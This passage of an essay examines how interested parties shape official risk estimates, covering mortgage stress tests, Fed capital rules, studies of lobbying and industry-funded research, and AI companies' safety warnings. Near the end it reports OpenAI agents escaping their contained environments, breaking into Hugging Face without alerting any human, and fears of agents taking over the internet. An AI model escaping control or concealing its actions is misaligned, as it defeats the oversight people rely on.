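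Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen, economists at the Federal Reserve's regional banks, explained why in a 2015 paper, *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*. They examined how the model handled 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, the most common American home loan, and found two faults. While the rule was in force, OFHEO never updated the model or its parameters, the numbers that turn a fall in house prices into a rate of default. It also assumed too mild a fall in house prices. Either fault alone made the model predict far smaller losses than the companies went on to suffer.

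The two faults multiply, as some invented figures show. A lender's loss is roughly

loss = amount lent × share that defaults × share lost on each default.

Suppose the companies have guaranteed $1,000 billion in loans and lose 30% on each loan that defaults. If the model predicts that 2% will default, the predicted loss is $6 billion. Suppose also that updating the parameters would double the default rate, and that assuming a realistic fall in house prices would double it again. With both corrections, the rate is 8% and the loss is $24 billion. With only one, the predicted loss is $12 billion.

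### Influence or neglect

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had an interest in a mild test because it would let them hold less capital, which raises shareholders' returns. They also had a way to put pressure on their regulator, OFHEO, because Congress approved its budget every year and the companies had many allies there. OFHEO's 2006 report on Fannie Mae's accounting described how the company's lobbyists had tried to get Congress to cut the regulator's funding until its director was replaced. A regulator in that position might hesitate to tighten a rule.

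But Frame, Gerardi and Willen's finding that the model failed does not show that the companies caused the failure. A separate rule, based on the size of the companies' business, already required them to hold about $58 billion at the end of 2007. They therefore had little to gain from a stress test that required only $39 billion, since they still had to hold the higher amount. Lobbyists who wanted the companies to hold less would have done better to attack the simpler rule.

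Neglect explains the stale parameters well enough. OFHEO had written the model into a regulation, so the staff would have had to propose a new rule and answer comments to change it, while also dealing with accounting scandals at both companies. One test of motive is whether OFHEO also ignored updates that the companies would have liked, and it probably did. House prices were rising quickly in the early 2000s and few borrowers defaulted, so re-estimating the model in 2004, for example, might have lowered the requirement, but OFHEO didn't change it then either.

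Congress, however, had fixed the mild scenario by law in 1992. Basing it on the worst slump on record ruled out anything worse than what had already happened, even though the requirement sounds strict. TEPCO's engineers similarly designed Fukushima Daiichi for the wave from Chile. American house prices fell by roughly a quarter nationwide after 2006, which they had not done since the 1930s. Many people with their own money at stake had not expected it either. The companies' political power better explains why Congress let them run with so little capital in general than why this one model was wrong.

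### The Federal Reserve's secret models

After the crash, Congress required the Federal Reserve to test large banks every year. The Fed publishes a severe scenario each February, with paths for unemployment, house prices, share prices and other variables. Banks submit data on their loans and investments, and the Fed calculates their losses with its own models. Until recently, the Fed described those models in general terms but did not release them in full.

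Since 2020 the stress test result has directly set part of each bank's capital requirement. If a bank's capital falls in the scenario by 4% of its risk-weighted assets (assets counted more heavily the riskier they are), the bank must hold a buffer of about 4% on top of the basic minimum, plus enough for a year of dividends. The buffer must be at least 2.5%. For a bank with $1,000 billion of such assets, each percentage point is $10 billion that it could otherwise lend or pay out to shareholders. Banks therefore have a large financial stake in the scenario's assumptions, especially how far house prices fall.

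On 24 December 2024 the Bank Policy Institute, the American Bankers Association, the US Chamber of Commerce and two Ohio business groups sued the Fed over its stress tests in a federal court in Ohio. They argued that the tests' models and scenarios work as binding rules, which American law requires an agency to publish in draft and consider comments on. They did not object to stress testing itself. The day before the suit, the Fed had announced that it would seek comment on its models and scenarios, because changes in administrative law had made its old practice harder to defend.

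In April 2025 the Fed proposed averaging each bank's stress test results over two years to make its capital requirement less volatile. In October it published its models, its method for designing scenarios and a draft of the 2026 scenario for comment. This was the first time banks could comment on a scenario in draft. Michael Barr, who had led bank supervision at the Fed until that February, voted against the proposals, warning that they would weaken the test. In February 2026 the Fed adopted the scenario but did not use it to change how much capital banks had to hold, leaving their existing buffers in place until 2027, when it expected to have revised its models in response to the comments.

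### Publish the test, or keep it secret

The banks have a reasonable case for openness. A secret model can be wrong for years without anyone outside noticing, and a bank cannot show that the Fed made a mistake if it cannot see how the Fed reached a figure. When requirements move unpredictably, banks hold extra capital in case next year's result is worse, or avoid kinds of lending on which they think the model projects large losses. Openness also helps people who want a stricter test, because academics can then check whether the Fed's models would have predicted the losses of 2008, as Frame, Gerardi and Willen could with OFHEO's model.

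The Fed also made a case for secrecy when it declined to release its full models in 2019. Suppose two kinds of loan would each lose 8% in a real crisis, but the model predicts a loss of only 4% for one of them. A bank that knows the model can move $100 billion from the other kind into that one and cut its predicted loss from $8 billion to $4 billion, though it would still lose $8 billion in a real crisis. If twenty banks do this, they all hold the same misjudged loans and get into trouble together. Like Chubu's engineers, the banks would be searching for a result that complies, but they would not have to lie or break any rule.

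Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams model the trade-off between secrecy and disclosure in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2023). In their model, banks game a test they can see, but secrecy deters them from making some loans that would benefit society. A regulator can reduce this deterrent by making the secret test easier, but some disclosure may still be best, for example if capital shortfalls are not too costly. Secrecy may also be less effective than it appears. Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala found in 2015 that a bank's losses in one year's test closely predicted its losses in the next, so banks could partly anticipate their results.

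OFHEO's record does not settle this argument. Its public model failed, but mainly because the model was old and its scenario mild, and Frame, Gerardi and Willen did not show that the companies had tuned their loans to it. The failure does show the danger of delay. If every change to a model has to go through months of comment, mostly from banks with full-time staff for the purpose, supervisors will be tempted to leave the model alone. Requiring them to re-estimate it every year would reduce that risk while keeping the model public.

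A bank can adjust its loans to a draft scenario only if it sees the draft before the day the Fed measures those loans. The Fed's October proposals would have moved that day from the end of December to the end of September, before the draft comes out. This would have prevented banks from reshuffling their loans at the last minute, but not from shifting gradually towards loans for which a published model projects lower losses.

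### Where pressure enters a scenario

The assumed fall in house prices in the Fed's severe scenario shrank from 38% in 2023 to 36% in 2024, 33% in 2025 and about 30% in 2026. This trend began before the lawsuit, and the Fed had already published a guideline that ties the fall to how expensive houses are compared with incomes, so the smaller falls do not by themselves show that the Fed has been going easy on the banks. The assumed fall in commercial property prices went from 40% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, then back to about 40% in the scenario that banks had been able to comment on. Unemployment reached 10% every time. Announcing a formula in advance makes it much easier for the Fed to defend a scenario's severity and for others to spot an unexplained departure from the formula. The IEA has no such formula for how quickly electric cars spread under Current Policies, so critics on both sides can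 accuse it of choosing the answer.

Critics of the two institutions also fought over different scenarios. Alongside its severe scenario, the Fed publishes a baseline close to what professional forecasters expect, and hardly anyone argues about the baseline because it does not set the capital buffer. No scenario in the energy outlook triggers a payment, so the outlook's influence depends on which scenario investors and ministers take to be normal, and oil producers and climate campaigners have focused on shaping that choice. The order of the scenarios can matter only in the energy outlook, where a minister who reads one chapter will probably read the first one with numbers in it. A bank's capital requirement would be the same wherever the Fed printed the severe scenario. Nobody has measured how much the order changes what readers believe, but an experimenter could do so cheaply by giving half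 of a group of investors the 2025 outlook with its scenario chapters swapped.

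## Statistical studies of lobbying, research funding and votes

The energy agency and the Federal Reserve are only two institutions, so their scenarios cannot show how often money changes an official view of risk. Other researchers have looked for patterns across thousands of mortgage lenders, rules, scientific papers and counties. Patterns in samples that large are unlikely to be due to chance. But companies choose whether to lobby or sponsor a study, and whatever led them to that choice may also explain the result.

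Such a pattern can mislead because lobbying can predict risky lending very well without having changed any rules. Suppose 20 of 100 lenders make risky loans whatever the rules are. If half of the risky lenders and a tenth of the others lobby, 18 lenders lobby, and 10 of them (56%) are risky. Of the 82 that don't lobby, 10 (12%) are risky.

### Mortgage lenders before the crash

In *A Fistful of Dollars* (2011), the International Monetary Fund economists Igan, Mishra and Tressel tried to overcome this problem for the American housing boom. Companies that lobby the federal government must report how much they spend and on which bills. The economists matched these reports to the records of almost 9,000 mortgage lenders in 378 metropolitan areas from 1999 to 2007. They counted only lobbying on mortgage lending and on securitisation, which means bundling loans and selling them to investors. The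 matched lenders had spent roughly half a billion dollars on this lobbying by 2006.

The average loan was 1.97 times the borrower's yearly income. For lenders that lobbied, the ratio was about 0.15 higher than for comparable lenders in the same area and year, or $9,000 of extra debt for a household earning $60,000. After a year of heavier lobbying, a lender also tended to sell a larger share of its loans and expand faster.

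The lobbying lenders did worse in the crash. Where their market share had grown unusually fast (by one standard deviation), the share of borrowers behind on their mortgages in 2008 was almost 1.5 percentage points higher. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, their shares lost 37% more than those of other financial firms, after adjusting for the market. Their shares gained 27% more when the government announced its bailout. The government rescued fewer than 1% of all lenders, but lobbying lenders were about seven percentage points more likely to be rescued. A firm that expects a rescue has even less to lose than Shavell's firm with too few assets.

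Igan and colleagues tested in several ways whether risky lenders simply lobby more. They compared each lender with itself over time, which controls for any permanent taste for risk. The link between lobbying and riskier lending remained but was modest. A one-standard-deviation rise in lobbying went with an increase of 0.02 to 0.11 in the loan-to-income ratio. But a lender's taste for risk can change, and a lender that decides to move into riskier loans may hire lobbyists at the same time.

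Lenders that lobbied on other financial matters, such as money laundering, did not make larger loans relative to borrowers' income, so a general habit of lobbying can't explain the result. But a risky lender would naturally lobby on mortgage rules in particular, so this comparison doesn't answer the main objection.

Another test used state laws against predatory lending, meaning loans on abusive terms. When a state passed such a law, lenders that lobbied cut their loan-to-income ratios more than other lenders did. Igan and colleagues took this as a sign that the lobbying lenders had been taking more risk beforehand, which fits the view that risky firms lobby more. The test is more useful as evidence that legal limits restrained these lenders, which suggests that defeating a federal limit would have had real consequences.

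To test the link between lobbying and unpaid mortgages, the study also used the distance between a lender's headquarters and Washington. Distance makes lobbying more expensive but should not affect how borrowers in a particular city behave. The link remained. However, distance is a rough guide to lobbying. Ameriquest and Countrywide, two large lenders well known for their political spending, were both based in California.

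Igan and colleagues did not claim that lobbying caused the risky lending, because lenders that lobby heavily "may be the risky type to begin with". They were also unsure of the lenders' motives, since some may have sincerely believed that their loans were safe and lobbied to tell Congress so. But lobbying lenders sold a growing share of their loans, which is odd if they thought the loans were safe, and they loosened their standards most from 2005 to 2007, when signs of trouble were visible. Still, their share prices could hardly have fallen so far if they had passed all of the risk to others. Some of their managers may have sincerely believed the loans were safe, like the managers who bought houses at the peak.

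The case is weakest on Congress. Between 1999 and 2006, 93% of the bills that would have tightened lending rules failed to become law. Most bills of every kind fail, so that figure reveals little about what Congress would have done without lobbying.

### Business comments on draft rules

Federal agencies usually have to seek comments on a draft rule, so researchers can compare the draft with the final version to see how the text changed. Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, did this for more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001, which had drawn almost 1,700 comments. Final rules tended to move toward what business commenters wanted, whereas other commenters had no such influence. The effect was stronger when businesses supplied a larger share of the comments. Earlier studies had found little sign that business had disproportionate influence.

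Starting from the draft partly deals with the selection problem, because an agency that already agreed with industry would have written its agreement into the draft. But companies may comment most when a draft contains an expensive mistake that officials are happy to correct. Business comments and changes to the draft would then be correlated because the comments were right.

Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied the White House budget office's review of rules before agencies issue them. They analyzed more than 1,500 rules using a statistical model designed to correct for selection. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied the office, but not when only public interest groups did. The correction depends on how accurately the model describes the selection process, and the results can't show whether the changes made the rules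 better or worse.

Officials can also discuss a comment at length without acting on it. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, especially those from well-funded groups, apparently to protect the rule in court. Counting citations as influence would therefore overestimate what companies achieve.

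Companies may gain an advantage just by supplying most of the detail that regulators receive. Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters studied 90 Environmental Protection Agency rules on toxic substances. According to The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms*, regulated firms submitted the vast majority of the detailed comments and dominated the informal meetings with officials. An agency has to answer detailed comments or risk losing in court, so firms that write more of them take up more of its attention.

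Artificial intelligence fits this pattern less closely. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected the comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Excluding mass mailings and short comments, which came mostly from individuals, left 2,664. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. Comments of the same length from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many, and university comments cited research articles about eight times as often as business comments did.

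Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the idea that AI companies overwhelm regulators with technical information. This finding is limited because a company that describes how its own system behaves may cite nothing and still give the agency information that no outsider could check. Trade associations, which usually speak for companies, cited legal sources more than three times as often as companies did, so some companies may leave legal citations to their association. About half of the business comments cited the company's own work, which was not reliably different from the share in other groups. But 64% of the research papers that businesses cited from their own staff had not been peer reviewed, compared with 39% for universities.

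Tran and colleagues could not measure influence, because many of the proposals have not yet led to rules. They also did not measure how risky each company was, so we can't tell from their study whether riskier firms lobby more. The study covers only what officials receive in public, and companies also use meetings, testimony and the press.

### Biased answers and biased questions

Sponsors can also influence the research that officials read, either by getting a favourable answer to a question or by affecting which questions scientists ask. At the coastal plant, the first kind of influence would produce a study of the sand that wrongly finds no sign of large waves, while the second would produce ten excellent studies of concrete and none of the sand.

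The evidence on how funding affects research results is strongest in medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical-evidence organisation Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Company-funded studies reported that the product worked 27% more often, and their overall conclusions favoured it 34% more often. If 50 of every 100 other studies found that a drug worked, about 64 of every 100 company-funded studies would.

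Company-funded studies did about as well as others on the usual checks of quality, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment, so sloppy methods don't explain the gap. Sponsors can still compare their drug with a weak competitor or leave disappointing results unpublished. There is also an innocent explanation, which is that companies pay for large trials mainly when earlier tests went well. This is the same problem as with the lenders, and combining more studies of the same kind doesn't remove it.

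*The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 36 studies of how research questions are chosen. Nineteen compared research topics by funder and showed that companies favour work on things they can sell. Seven used internal industry documents, which revealed deliberate attempts to steer whole fields towards topics that helped the industry in court or in politics. The other ten questioned researchers, who generally knew that a sponsor could affect their priorities.

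Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt (2015) found that the American sugar industry, which could not deny that sugar rots teeth, promoted research on ways to prevent decay without eating less sugar. In 1971, a federal institute's first call for proposals for its tooth decay programme incorporated 78% of a report the industry had submitted. Good scientists could then do honest work on topics the industry had helped choose.

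Bias in which questions scientists study is harder to detect than bias in their answers, because there is no faulty paper to find. It is also harder to define, because there is no agreed list of questions that scientists ought to ask, whereas medical reviewers can compare a company's answer with an independent answer to the same question. In Holman and Bruner's simulation, funding goes to scientists who already use methods that suit the funder, which suggests how a field's priorities could change without anyone directing it.

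*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss and colleagues, 2025) compared research from five leading AI companies and six American universities. It covered 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, drawn from 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. Company research increasingly concentrated on work done before release, such as testing models and aligning them (getting them to behave as intended). Company researchers paid less attention than before to problems after release, such as bias. The study also found large gaps in research on medical and financial uses, misinformation, and persuasive or addictive features.

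Research before release benefits a company because a model that follows instructions is a better product, whereas research on addictive features could lead to fewer customers. However, alignment research also bears on loss of control, so commercial interest has evidently not stopped companies from studying that danger. Companies also hold most of the records of how people use their systems, which makes it difficult for university researchers to study problems after release, even if they want to.

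In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) found a similar gap by searching the titles and abstracts of papers at the leading technical AI conferences. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, roughly 2,000 concerned AI safety, but only ten dealt with threats to users' thinking or mental health. Two discussed addiction, and none discussed deskilling, the loss of abilities that people hand over to AI. The search probably overstates the neglect, because psychologists and doctors publish elsewhere and a paper may describe the same problem in different terms.

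Chalkidis and Søgaard suspect that industry has captured the academic agenda, but they present this as their own perception and list other possible causes. The law already requires companies to address some harms, such as discrimination. Offensive text is easy to collect and label, while deskilling may take years to appear. A conference that rewards quick, measurable results could neglect deskilling even if no company funded the research.

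### Relief, preparedness and votes

A government may neglect a future disaster even when no company wants it to. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied federal spending and presidential elections in American counties from 1988 to 2004. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million a year on disaster preparedness. Healy and Malhotra compared each county with itself over time, controlling for national swings and the county's vote in the previous election.

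Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county increased the party's vote share there by about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect, and the estimate was slightly negative. Preparedness projects that began and ended within a single presidential term did no better, so the result wasn't just due to voters crediting the wrong president.

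Preparedness nevertheless appeared to be an excellent investment. A 1% increase over the previous two election cycles went with 0.105% less damage in the current one. The two cycles' spending averaged $670 million and damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so the return in one cycle was

(0.00105 × $47 billion) / (0.01 × $670 million) ≈ $7.37 per dollar.

A levee still works after the next election, though it wears out. Healy and Malhotra assumed 4% interest and 6% wear each year, which makes each four-year cycle's benefit worth about two-thirds of the one before, and estimated a total benefit of about $15. This figure has become famous but is uncertain, because the margin of error on the 0.105 implies a total from roughly $3 to $27. The $15 is also an average over projects the government chose to fund, and the next project on the list would probably return less.

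Counties that had voted more heavily for the president's party also received more relief, about 1.8% more for each extra percentage point of the vote. A president who sends relief to friendly counties may send them other favours too. Healy and Malhotra controlled for past votes and total federal spending, which reduces this problem. They also found that only payments to individuals won votes, and that money for shared purposes such as clearing debris did not. This changes the meaning of their main result, because voters may have been rewarding cheques more than they were ignoring the future.

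Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, challenge the idea that voters don't care about prevention. In 2021 they explained the difference between disaster prevention and relief to 2,932 American adults and asked which the government should put first. Prevention was the choice of 69%, and relief of 20%. Majorities of Trump voters and of people who distrust the government also chose prevention. Support for prevention fell only a little after people read arguments for relief. Respondents judging hypothetical governors rewarded spending on prevention more than spending on relief. Real ballot measures on disaster prevention also passed as often as other measures.

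The two studies can both be right. A survey tells people what a governor spent on prevention, but in an ordinary election few voters hear about a flood that was prevented. Gilens and colleagues also cite evidence that state legislators wrongly think their constituents care more about relief. If so, politicians expect no reward for prevention and keep quiet about it, so voters don't reward them. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short argues that officials should feel emboldened to spend more. They would be wise to publicise that spending as well, since answering a survey commits respondents to nothing and the 2009 results came from real votes.

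Interested actors can explain this neglect only if somebody profits from it. Builders on flood plains may prefer weak rules, but contractors would profit from building flood defences, and no large industry campaigns for counties to be unprepared. A missing sea wall or an unfunded plan for an AI accident could have the same mundane cause. The problem should be worse for disasters that would exhaust the state's funds. A politician who ignores the risk of an ordinary flood can still win votes by handing out relief afterwards, but nobody can promise relief for a disaster that large.

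### What state committees wrote about AI

*Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compared the research literature with reports from AI study committees in the eighteen American states that had published them. For the literature, it used the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue compiled from 65 documents that classify the dangers of AI. The study counted a risk if a report mentioned it at all.

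| Risk | Share of research documents | Share of state reports |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones | 48% | 0% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 33% | 5% |
| Concentration of power and unfair distribution of benefits | 41% | 16% |
| Greater inequality and worse jobs | 41% | 44% |
| Lack of transparency | 33% | 50% |
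| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |

Chance cannot explain the first row. If each of the 18 committees had independently had a 48% chance of mentioning the risk, the probability that all of them would omit it is less than 1 in 100,000. But the comparison is uneven, as Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge, because a paper meant to classify every danger of AI will naturally list more of them than a committee advising a governor on schools and public services.

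Companies had a way to influence the reports, since 19 of the 35 outsiders who informed New Jersey's committee came from industry, compared with 11 from universities and three from civic groups. The reports also discussed benefits more than risks. Migineishvili and colleagues gave each state up to two points for how fully it discussed each subject. On government services, the 18 states together earned 30 of 36 possible points for benefits and 21 for risks, and on farming they mentioned no risks.

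However, industry pressure doesn't explain the pattern of omissions well. The committees discussed biased systems and lost jobs about as often as the researchers did, or more, even though both can lead to lawsuits, expensive audits and bad publicity. An industry that could edit the reports would have had good reason to remove these topics first. Some AI companies also warn publicly about loss of control.

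A likelier explanation is that state committees wrote about what states do. States run schools, license doctors and enforce laws against discrimination, while the federal government handles weapons and national defence. Eleven of the 18 reports also gave economic growth as a reason for studying AI, and a committee with that aim could put the benefits first without being lobbied. Timing may also matter, since Vermont published its report in 2020, long before most officials had used a chatbot. A better test of industry influence would compare committees that heard from many companies with committees that heard from few, but with only 18 reports it could detect only a very large difference.

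### Rules that nobody drafted

All of these studies count things that exist, such as bills, draft rules, published papers and committee reports. *Ex Parte*, an article on lobbying before agencies publish draft rules, argues that groups both build and block agendas at that stage. Non-decisions like the one in Gary leave no comments to count, so the figures for business influence on draft rules could be too low, even if some of the changes counted were sensible corrections.

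Statistical studies can solve part of the selection problem when an event outside people's control changes their access to power. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) studied lobbyists who had once worked for an American senator. When the senator left office, the lobbyists' revenue fell by 24%, although their expertise hadn't changed. Their clients had evidently been paying for a connection as well as for expertise. This is much stronger evidence of a channel of influence than a correlation between lobbying and risky loans, but it doesn't show that the connection ever changed a law, and the access may have got clients very little.

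A correlation also cannot show which estimate of a danger was right. The mortgage study comes closest, because borrowers did default and lenders did fail. A researcher could prove that lobbying had halved the official risk estimate for an event that has not happened, such as a meltdown or a loss of control, and still not know whether the original estimate was double the true risk.

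## Artificial intelligence: companies that warn about their own product

TEPCO, Exxon and the factory owners of Gujarat all gained when officials thought a danger was small. The largest artificial intelligence companies don't fit that pattern. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and its main rival, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called for slower development because AI might escape human control. Both companies had recently filed to sell shares to the public. Yandle's bootleggers are an example of one reason a company might exaggerate the danger of its own product, but there are at least three other explanations for what the two companies did.

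### Who warned and who objected

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned on 8 September and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". His posts spread widely, partly because of an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks without supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. Investigators found that more than 1,000 agents had escaped the closed environments meant to hold them over several months, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). About 700 followed a single leader into Hugging Face, and none alerted a human.

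Four days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive published a plan for slowing AI development, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI was speeding up the development of its own successors and that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with an employee's access, that companies in democratic countries agree to limit the pace of development, and that governments then negotiate with China. Anthropic committed to the first step. Amodei said he was not proposing to halt training.

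Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed the same day that Anthropic's head called for an AI slowdown, and postponed his company's share sale until 2027, citing safety. Elon Musk agreed too. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the American government to help set the pace of AI development, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026).

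Two days later, President Trump called efforts to limit AI a "conspiracy" and dismissed talk of danger as a "hoax" designed to help China, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, took a phone call from Trump on a conference stage and agreed that there had been too much alarm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*. Huang thought companies could choose their own pace. China's Global Times, by contrast with Trump, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold China back, as the essayist Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

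The objectors have interests as well. Companies train their models on Nvidia's chips, so a slowdown could reduce Nvidia's orders. Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips out of China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Trump governs an economy in which AI has driven much of the recent growth. The tobacco industry used doubt as a political tool for decades, and people who profit from AI could do the same. But doubt can also be honest, and it is more likely to be if the doubters can describe what would change their minds, as Huang apparently can. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *AI #188*, reports that Huang regards safety as an engineering problem that the companies will solve, but becomes very cautious when he considers that they might not be able to. His quarrel with Amodei may therefore be mainly about how hard the problem is.

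### Four explanations for the warnings

Perhaps the leaders believe what they say. If so, they should express the same fears in private, keep warning when it costs them money, and accept rules that bind their own companies. Amodei was working on the risks of AI by 2016, before Anthropic existed, but sincerity alone doesn't explain why he builds the technology. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a careful company can start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. He concedes that this works best for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. Acting on this argument is also profitable, but that doesn't make it insincere. The students who represented one side of the Texas motorcycle lawsuit were also sincere when they read the file in that side's favour.

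A company's warning about its product can also advertise it, since a product that might end humanity must be powerful. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the big companies were using safety to create "a wall or a moat" against smaller ones. An agreement among rivals to slow down would resemble a cartel, and The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* notes that competition authorities might not allow it. If companies issue warnings to market their products and keep out rivals, the warnings should peak before companies raise money, the leading companies should favour rules that burden small firms more, and no company should delay a profitable product.

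Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, thinks the warnings draw attention away from harm AI already does, for example in weapons that kill people. If she is right, people who hear warnings about extinction would probably worry less about surveillance or biased software, and the companies' own proposals would probably leave such harms out.

Finally, a company that expects regulation may want to write it before others do. Kevin Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about regulatory capture, and 15 named agenda-setting as a way industry exerts influence, more than named any other. The experts mostly feared weak rules, no rules, or rules that favoured some goals over others. Their answers are informed opinions rather than measurements of influence. In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue that a company can also use safety techniques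 to shape regulation, by developing its own tests and alignment methods and steering regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. Companies with this aim would probably be early to propose auditors, thresholds and units of measurement.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the distraction hypothesis in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, and others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe in any case.

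Legislatures have limited time for hearings, so attention to future AI risks could displace attention to present harms. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The senators did address present harms, with one hearing about journalism and another about faked election videos. State committees also wrote about biased software and lost jobs. Leach's evidence of industry influence is that the 21 witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and that participants used their accounts of AI to present some kinds of regulation as unworkable or even anti-American.

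The dangers listed in companies' safety frameworks give the hypothesis more support, though not much. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, covered four: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models that act on their own. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and left it to other policies, such as limits on using its products for political campaigning. A company that wanted to talk about extinction and avoid scrutiny of its chatbots might do that. But in the same revision, OpenAI moved several forms of loss of control, including models that copy themselves or undermine their safeguards, to a list of research topics with looser requirements. A company using loss of control as a distraction would have kept it prominent. Google DeepMind, which has similar commercial interests, added harmful manipulation to its framework five months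 later.

Companies can use the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Independent experts wrote the code with comments from hundreds of participants, and model developers had separate workshops with them. The code went through several public drafts, which show how its treatment of each danger changed. The first draft, in November 2024, listed loss of control and large-scale discrimination among the dangers of the most powerful models. By the third draft, in March 2025, companies had to assess four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Discrimination had become one of the risks they might consider. The final code of July 2025 kept the same four required dangers.

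Loss of control stayed in every draft of the code, while discrimination, a present harm that exposes companies to lawsuits, did not stay compulsory. The Act's preamble mentions both, so the law alone doesn't explain the difference. But other parts of the Act already cover discriminatory systems in areas such as hiring and credit, which gave the drafters an ordinary reason to leave discrimination out. Manipulation, also a present harm, stayed in. The whole industry didn't welcome the emphasis on catastrophe either, since Meta refused to sign the code.

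Responses to an earlier European consultation suggest that businesses may adjust how worried they sound. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, examined 348 submissions from 2020 and 2021 in which organisations both filled in a survey and wrote freely about AI. An AI model scored the written text from 0 to 5 for concern. Business associations sounded about one point more concerned in their text than in their survey answers. The gap was smaller or reversed for public authorities and several other groups. Business associations may have been trying to look responsible, but the scores and the survey may also measure different things. Across all organisations, the scores for concern about safety had almost no correlation with the survey answers (0.03). Batzdorfer and Santagiustina do not treat the gap as evidence of strategy.

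### What the companies asked for and paid for

Companies that warn about the same danger can support very different laws. In 2024 OpenAI opposed a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models guard against catastrophe. Anthropic asked legislators to remove the state's power to act before any harm had happened, won several changes, and then judged the bill probably worth passing. The governor vetoed it. By June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted governments to have the sort of power Anthropic had objected to. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes him as writing that the release of a dangerous model "should be blocked or reversed" if it failed to meet high safety standards. He may have changed his mind because the models had become more dangerous, but Anthropic had also grown into a market leader that could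 afford to comply.

Amodei released two proposals with that essay, one for testing models and one for dealing with lost jobs, and promised substantial funding for both. The jobs proposal is evidence against the distraction explanation, at least for Anthropic. OpenAI's economists had complained of pressure over research on job losses.

In October, Politico reported on a bill that Anthropic was discussing privately with lawmakers. Wilkins (2026) summarises its terms in *Anthropic Secretly Lobbying Government to Only Shut Down an AI Model*. The government could shut down a model that threatened to kill or seriously injure at least 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a devastating cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. An outside monitor would have 72 hours to report the danger to the Department of Commerce,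 which could then take the evidence to a federal judge.

Only very capable models could do that much harm, so this power would apply mainly to companies like Anthropic and would do little to keep out small rivals. The power fits the fourth explanation better, because its thresholds determine which harms the government may ignore. An official could not use it against a model that wrongly denied 10,000 people a loan, or one likely to kill 40. Amodei's proposals on China fit the barrier explanation more closely. He wants measures against unauthorised distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. These measures would protect Anthropic's prices, though they may also protect national security.

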